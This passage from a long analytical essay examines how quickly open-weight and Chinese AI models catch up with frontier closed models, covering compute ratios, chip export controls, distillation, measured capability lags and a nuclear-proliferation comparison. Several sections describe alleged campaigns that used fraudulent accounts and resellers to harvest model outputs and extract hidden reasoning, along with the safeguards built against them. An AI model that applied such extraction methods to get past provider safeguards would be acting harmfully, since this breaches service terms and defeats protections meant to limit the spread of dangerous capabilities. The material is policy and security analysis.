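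Borrowing other companies' methods doesn't close the gap either, because richer companies can also borrow from poorer ones, especially when the poorer ones publish their weights. The borrower also has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Ho thinks distillation helps poorer companies more, perhaps several times more, but he doubts it makes up for a factor of ten. He calls his evidence "pretty limited" and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this.

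DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious counterexample, if the estimate for o1 is roughly right. Ho treats reasoning as an exceptional advance and points out that OpenAI made it first. Chinese models also follow American ones closely in general, which is broader evidence. In a 2026 podcast, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, put the US advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to 1. It cited researchers who estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, while test scores put its best models about six and a half months behind.

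These numbers fit the formula rather well if we use the ratio of compute instead of the ratio of costs. If the poorer side has a sixteenth of the compute and the lag is 13 months, g is about 13, close to Epoch's best guess. To cut the lag to six and a half months at the same g, the poorer side needs the equivalent of four times as much compute. 80,000 Hours attributes a gain of that size to distillation.

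So a company with a tenth of the compute can be close behind the leader, even if Ho is right that it will not lead. A tenfold shortage puts it one year behind at g = 10, ten months behind at g = 16, and just over two years behind at g = 3. The lag stays steady only while the shortage does, and Ho sees reasons for the lag to grow over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and they can use their own best models for AI research.

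### Chip export controls

The US government tries to keep the shortage large. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it extended the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It loosened its policy in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The US then approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but according to 80,000 Hours the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's chip industry.

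The largest gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent computing abroad. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that sold them computing time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as a result. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reported that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expected rented foreign computing to make up a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

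BIS closed much of this hole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Linked data centres count as one.
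- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If developers get 30 per cent of that in practice, 750 chips would need about seven months for the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch attributes to DeepSeek-R1. The threshold is therefore low enough to hinder a company that wants to train a frontier model quickly, but it will hinder less each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, the same chips could then train a model as good as R1 in three weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more generally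 that anyone monitoring compute must either track smaller and smaller amounts over time or monitor very broadly from the start.

Reports of delays appeared almost at once. The most detailed is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November 2026 that relies on unnamed sources. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI has released a major model every six months since July 2025. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

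The rule can't have caused the first of these delays, since it had been in force for only a few days. One source partly blamed that delay on American companies' efforts to block distillation. Moonshot's estimate is also a worst case, and the company is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. But some slowdown is plausible. If a company releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. If it releases one a year, the average age is six months, which adds three months to its lag even if each new model is as good as it would have been anyway.

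Chip controls affect the small group only indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that train some of the strongest open-weight models and so delaying the release of a model with the capability the group wants. The controls have no effect once the weights are published. The November rule also removed a separate export classification for AI model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 and said four months later it would not enforce.

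## How much does training on a rival's answers speed up imitation?

A developer that cannot afford to match a stronger model's training run can save part of the cost by training on that model's answers. This is called distillation, and it falls between copying a model and reproducing it. The imitator gets a separate model that behaves like the original on the kinds of questions it was trained on, but does not get the original's weights. Similarly, a biosimilar drug is close to the original medicine but not identical.

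### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. A 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of many in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story from November 2026, is a small example of the usual steps:

1. Choose questions that exercise the skill the student should learn, such as difficult problems in mathematics.
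2. Put them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its step-by-step reasoning if the service shows it.
3. Filter the results. The Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another model translate them, which gave 10,750 examples in two languages.
4. Continue the student's training on these examples, so that it learns to produce similar text. The student in Shanghai was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

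The last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which works only if the student is already a capable model. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-72B on an enormous amount of text, and 10,750 examples could not have replaced that training.

"Distillation" originally meant only training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Customers of a closed service usually see only the text, so an outsider has less to train on than the model's owner, who can distil smaller versions for sale.

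An imitator can also use the teacher to write practice problems, clean training data or grade the student's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Simple answers such as sums are easy to check, but it takes a strong model to judge whether a large program still works after a student has rewritten it in another language.

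### How close the student gets

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI collected the scores in the table. AIME is a competition for strong school mathematicians, MATH contains easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains the hard science questions that Epoch used to measure the lag of small models.

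| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B student scored about nine points lower than R1 on GPQA Diamond, but it can run on a single gaming card. R1, a mixture-of-experts model like K3, is too large for that. The smallest student scored 33.8 per cent, which is weaker than it looks because GPQA questions have four options and guessing scores 25 per cent.

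Some skills also transfer better than others. The 7B student scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but only about two-thirds as high on GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge of science. We can't tell from the table how much the students improved, because it doesn't give their scores before distillation.

In the same Epoch essay, Ho estimated the gain by asking how much more pre-training a model would have needed to reach the same score without a teacher. The answer was several times more for GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times or more for MATH. Such a large difference between two tests made him distrust both, so he looked for cases where a student kept about 95 per cent of the teacher's performance across many tasks:

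- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so he treats six as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

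One of these savings is in data and the other is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into a saving in compute. They are still the main basis for Ho's view that distillation cuts compute several-fold, but by less than ten-fold.

He adds four caveats. Small students can't hold all of a large teacher's knowledge, and he would be surprised if a model a hundredth of the size had the same broad abilities. Distilled models may be tuned to benchmarks and do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. The leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or to chosen customers, so imitators would have to train on the answers of older ones. Finally, a student probably can't learn to reason well across many kinds of task from examples alone, so its developer still has to build and run large-scale reinforcement learning.

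If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of s, the formula for a smaller developer's waiting time gives a wait that is ln(s)/ln(g) years shorter, where g is again the factor by which cost falls each year. A threefold saving shortens the wait by about four months if g is 20, and a sixfold saving shortens it by about nine months if g is 10. But measured values of g already include some of this effect, because developers of cheaper models often train on the answers of stronger ones. Subtracting these months from a forecast based on a measured g would therefore count part of the saving twice.

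### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies allow some distillation, and OpenAI sells tools for it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their output to build competing models. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

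| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Shared payment methods; account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
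| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data; timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the developers used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each account as Anthropic closed it. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but has not published the logs, so outsiders cannot check those attributions. It also has an interest in the result, since it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls.

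The three companies' shares of these totals differ widely. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's share would be about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of the roughly 4 billion used in the R1 and Qwen experiment, while MiniMax's would be over 100 billion. Lambert warns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that volume is a crude measure of impact. A teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

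Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have publicly answered the February claims. At a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

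The US government has sided with the companies. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. The day before, a House committee had unanimously backed a bill against them. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's models, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, an Italian news report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

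TecnoAndroid also describes a study in which researchers gave K3 the first 1 per cent of a passage of Claude's private reasoning. K3's reasoning and final answer both shifted clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary, which suggests that its training data included a lot of text like Claude's. The study does not establish who collected that text, or how much worse K3 would have been without it.

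OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports about 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning by more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the users were working together, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". The attempts peaked two or three days before Moonshot released K3's weights, too late to have helped that model much.

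Reuters found more ordinary uses of distillation. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that the practice had moved from research into mainstream industry. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories, though the government documents contain no instruction to use American models as teachers. The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weak evidence on whether the covert campaigns took place, because most of the work it covers was done openly.

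### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other reasons.

Nobody can directly measure how much distillation, or training on a rival's answers, speeds up imitation. CNAS points out that a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data no outsider has. Comparing test scores doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, but that could be because coding is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about coding.

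CNAS infers that distillation must be worthwhile, because otherwise these companies would be making a remarkable mistake. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for K3's output, 100 billion tokens cost $1.5 million. A company that spends tens of millions on a training run would pay that much for even a modest improvement.

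The measurements support a position between the two sides. Ho's several-fold saving is consistent with the fourfold gain that 80,000 Hours attributes to distillation, but that figure depends on the assumption that nothing else explains China's progress.

### Can companies close the channel?

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that, by the company's own count, the filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand.

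Anthropic now limits where a record of Claude's reasoning can go, uses two classifiers (programs that sort requests) to catch attempts to obtain it, and looks for patterns across accounts. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that this makes repeated attempts expensive but could also bill innocent customers. The article adds that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

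A 90 per cent fall and a 99 per cent fall could have very different consequences. A campaign that used to collect 100 billion tokens would still get 10 billion after a 90 per cent fall, more than twice what the R1 and Qwen experiment used. After a 99 per cent fall it would get 1 billion, a quarter of what the experiment used. The comparison is rough, because the fall applies only to reasoning and the 100 billion covers whole exchanges.

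OpenAI reported a similar result on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent of attempts against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This was also an internal test, and real attackers may find methods that the automated ones did not.

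Hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to prevent imitation, judging by an OpenAI study. Its researchers trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning. The other saw only what customers see: final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning. The first copy generally did better on cybersecurity tests after this stage. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both models could use the most compute tested, and with less compute the second copy did better, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the spread of dangerous skills. But a company can't hide its final answers from paying customers, and those answers seem to help imitators a good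 deal.

Imitators can also get answers elsewhere. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to Claude and promise not to share customers' conversations with Anthropic, so Anthropic may not see a campaign that runs there. Imitators can also buy logs of other people's conversations, a method Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have shared information about suspected campaigns since at least April, partly because an imitator blocked by one company can turn to another.

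The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, after Anthropic tightened its defences. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) stresses that the claim comes from anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence supports it.

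The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the only reported sign that the defences have slowed an open model, and one unnamed source blamed the delay partly on the crackdown. Anthropic accuses Z.AI of distilling Claude while developing the previous model, GLM-5.3, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. One delay with several possible causes is weak evidence, and the safeguards are too recent to have affected most of the models released so far.

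Developers can also train on answers from open-weight models, and no company can block access to those models. A developer can download K3 and generate as many answers as their chips allow, without an account that could be banned. If K3 did learn from Claude, anyone who trains on K3's answers picks up some of Claude's skills second-hand.

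## How far behind the best closed models are open ones?

Outsiders can estimate how far behind an open model is by testing it, finding the older closed model that does equally well, and subtracting the release dates. They rarely know whether the developer caught up by its own research or by distillation, but the method doesn't depend on it.

### Working out a lag

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and tested it on mathematics, science, programming and hacking. It combined the results using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has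 ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about ten times in eleven.

Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months (187 days) earlier, on 11 December 2025. On cyber tasks it performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months (131 days) earlier, on 5 February 2026.

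Other measures give different lags for the same model:

| Measure | Closed model with similar results | Release of the closed model | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all skills | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days |
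| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 16 April and 28 May 2026 | 19 to 61 days |

CAISI's results contradict Z.ai's claim. In PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, a model rewrites a program in another language and hidden checks show whether the new version works. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7 per cent of the checks, and Opus 4.8 passed 60.7 per cent. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on this test, so its lag there was more than four months. School mathematics can't settle the question, because every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95 per cent on all three mathematics tests, too high for a lag to show.

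### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they give the time since closed models reached the level open models have now. The network defenders from the first section need the forward-looking lag, the time until open models reach the level the best closed models have now. Nobody can measure that lag until open models have reached that level.

The two measures can give very different gaps. ExploitBench scores models on how far they get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, earned 57 per cent. GLM-5.2 was four months behind by the backward measure, but that is little guide to how long an open model would take to match Mythos Preview.

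Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older example, came out 16 months after GPT-4, the lag shown in the table of replications above. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it only 71 days behind at release. He counts from the first day that a publicly available closed model equalled or beat the open model's score, which for Llama 3.1 was the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Both figures are correct. OpenAI had spent the time since GPT-4 mostly making its models cheaper and faster, so Llama 3.1 could come out 16 months after GPT-4 and still be close to the frontier.

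Forecasting the forward-looking lag means extending a trend. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay written just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale much as CAISI does. Based on a provisional score, K3's backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The essay then fitted a straight line to the scores of the best Chinese models and extended it to 161, its estimate for Mythos Preview. The line reached that score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026. Separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reached it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. By this method, the forward lag was roughly twice the backward one.

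The wait was shorter for one skill, building complete software attacks without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could do this, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in August, and CAISI assessed it as an open-weight model on 17 September, so the wait was between four and five and a half months, depending on which date one uses.

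Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is useful here. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Neither result shows that the two models are equally good. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. It was published on 16 October, so that frontier dates to between mid-March and mid-April, around when Mythos Preview was announced.

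An open model may have matched Mythos Preview's general ability by early November. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch's index. If K3.1 Pro did nearly as well on that index, it passed 161 seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, earlier than the essay's central forecasts. But Raschka used a different index, and the two indexes had given different results for K3.

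### The published measurements

Several groups have measured the lag with other tests. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data from METR, which estimates the longest task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and notes that Mozilla's technology chief called the study partly advocacy. Lyptus Research, a safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with help from ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

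Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three eras and chose different tests for each. They then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

| Source | Published | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
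| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Reasoning era; agentic era (models that carry out long tasks with tools) | 8.5 months; 4.8 and 6 months |
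| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, on the day the weights came out | About 2 to 6 months |

Nearly all of these estimates fall between three and nine months. That is fairly good agreement for such different methods, but the difference between three and nine months is large for someone planning when to repair a network.

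### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

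That rule is generous to open models. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Estimates of DeepSeek-R1's lag show the same problem. Raschka puts it 130 days behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, which agrees with the four months in the table of replications. Cloutier and colleagues found that the original R1 still trailed that model by 12 points on their tests. They counted OpenAI's model as matched only when DeepSeek released an improved version in May 2025, which gave a lag of 8.5 months.

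The choice of tests matters even more. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 95 days (about 3.1 months) behind on another of the firm's indexes, which Raschka used, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Raschka's figure includes 11 extra days because it counts to the release of the weights on 27 July, while the other two count to the announcement on 16 July. The rest of the difference comes from which tests each index includes and how it combines them. According to the essay on Chinese models, tests of tool use and short programming tasks made up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

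Cloutier and colleagues had a similar experience. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined measure, but they preferred Fable 5 for their own work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can tune their models for.

Private tests are a good check on this, because developers can't practise on questions they haven't seen. One 2026 analysis measured how long open models took to pass scores that closed models had already passed, on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, though some of the "private" benchmarks were only partly private. Some of the difference may also come from how people run private tests. To keep their questions secret, they often use outside hosting companies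 instead of the Chinese developer's own service, and a badly configured host lowers the score. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself and still got a poor result on PortBench, so hosting problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Lags also differ between skills, even closely related ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on attacks against simulated networks than on short cyber tasks, though AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer tests of that kind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting known security flaws but beat both at finding them, so a forecast based only on finding flaws would show no lag.

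Results also depend on how many tokens testers allow. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. A comparison with a low token limit may therefore miss much of what a stronger model can do.

### The gap grows between releases

The lag also depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

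The backward lag rises by one day each day and drops when someone releases a better open model. A new closed model doesn't change it, although it can raise the score that open developers have to match. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 31 points on the index Raschka used, but the lag was still counted from 1 September, when a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's score.

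An open model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows until the next release. If a model starts L days behind and the next one comes T days later, the average lag in between is L + T/2. K3 started 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If K3 had been the best open model for that whole period, the lag would have averaged 145 days and peaked at 195. Other open models came out in the meantime, so the true average was probably lower. Raschka's figures are measured on release day and Epoch's are daily averages, so the two aren't directly comparable.

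### Is the lag getting shorter?

The evidence conflicts on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate for cyber fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Cloutier and colleagues claim that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. But that pattern rests on three eras, and their figures for the last two don't fit it very well. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the second era, so halving would give 4.25 months in the third, but the agentic models took 4.8 and 6. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. The analysis of private and public benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

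Extending current trends doesn't give a reliable date for open models to catch up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The essay on Chinese models found that they would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but it found no catch-up date on Epoch's index. It is safer to assume that the lag will stay at several months, with no dependable trend in either direction.

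### Models that outsiders cannot test

These measurements all leave out any better model that a company has but doesn't sell. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected security teams got it in April. The public got Fable 5, probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, on 9 June.

A lag can be much longer when it is measured against the best model in existence instead of the best public one. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind because it matched Fable 5, which the public could use from June. If Mythos Preview already had the same ability in February, Ergo was 280 days behind, or about nine months. That is a reasonable guess, because the essay on Chinese models reports almost the same score for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but Anthropic may have improved Mythos Preview between February and April.

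Cloutier and colleagues reply that companies have always held models back. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If those two cases are typical, delays have become shorter and so can't explain why the measured lag fell in the agentic era, but two cases are too few to be sure. Open developers also hold models back. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish its safety work.

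Network defenders have a head start from when they get access to a new capability until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, Z.ai might still have released GLM-5.3 when it did, and defenders would have had no head start.

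## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

AI capabilities spread with a lag of months, but nuclear weapons took about sixty years to reach the nine states that have them today. People who hope governments can keep a dangerous capability in a few hands therefore often cite nuclear weapons. The strength of this example depends on why so few states have them, and scarce materials are only part of the reason.

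### The record

The table gives the time from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to each state's first test, or to the approximate date it first had a weapon if it never openly tested one.

| State | First test or weapon | Years after the first US test | Years after the previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 | – |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | August 1949 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
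| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | 4.7 |
| Israel | About 1967, no acknowledged test | About 22 | About 3 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | About 7 |
| South Africa (gave its weapons up) | By 1982, no acknowledged test | About 37 | About 8 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | About 16 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | 8.4 |

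New nuclear states have become rarer. Seven states had the bomb within 29 years of the first test, about one every four years. Only three more have built one in the 52 years since India's 1974 test, about one every 17 years, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of a Swedish peace institute's yearbook, estimates that the remaining nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American.

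Three other states gave up Soviet warheads that were on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to transfer the warheads to Russia in return for economic and security assistance.

Many more states could build nuclear weapons than have done so. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build them as a hedge. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, says that dozens of states could build or acquire nuclear weapons and only ten have. If about two dozen other states could build them, the nine states that have them today are roughly a quarter of all the states that could.

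Forecasters expected the Soviet bomb too late, and later expected nuclear weapons to spread to more states than they did. In 1949 an American intelligence report estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. In early 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study listing eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had it by then, India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did. Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

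Analysts had underestimated a determined rival but overestimated nearly all other countries. Asterisk attributes the overestimates to a belief that the barriers were technical, and that any state able to build a bomb would therefore build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but he was generalising from a few great powers.

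### Uranium, plutonium and know-how

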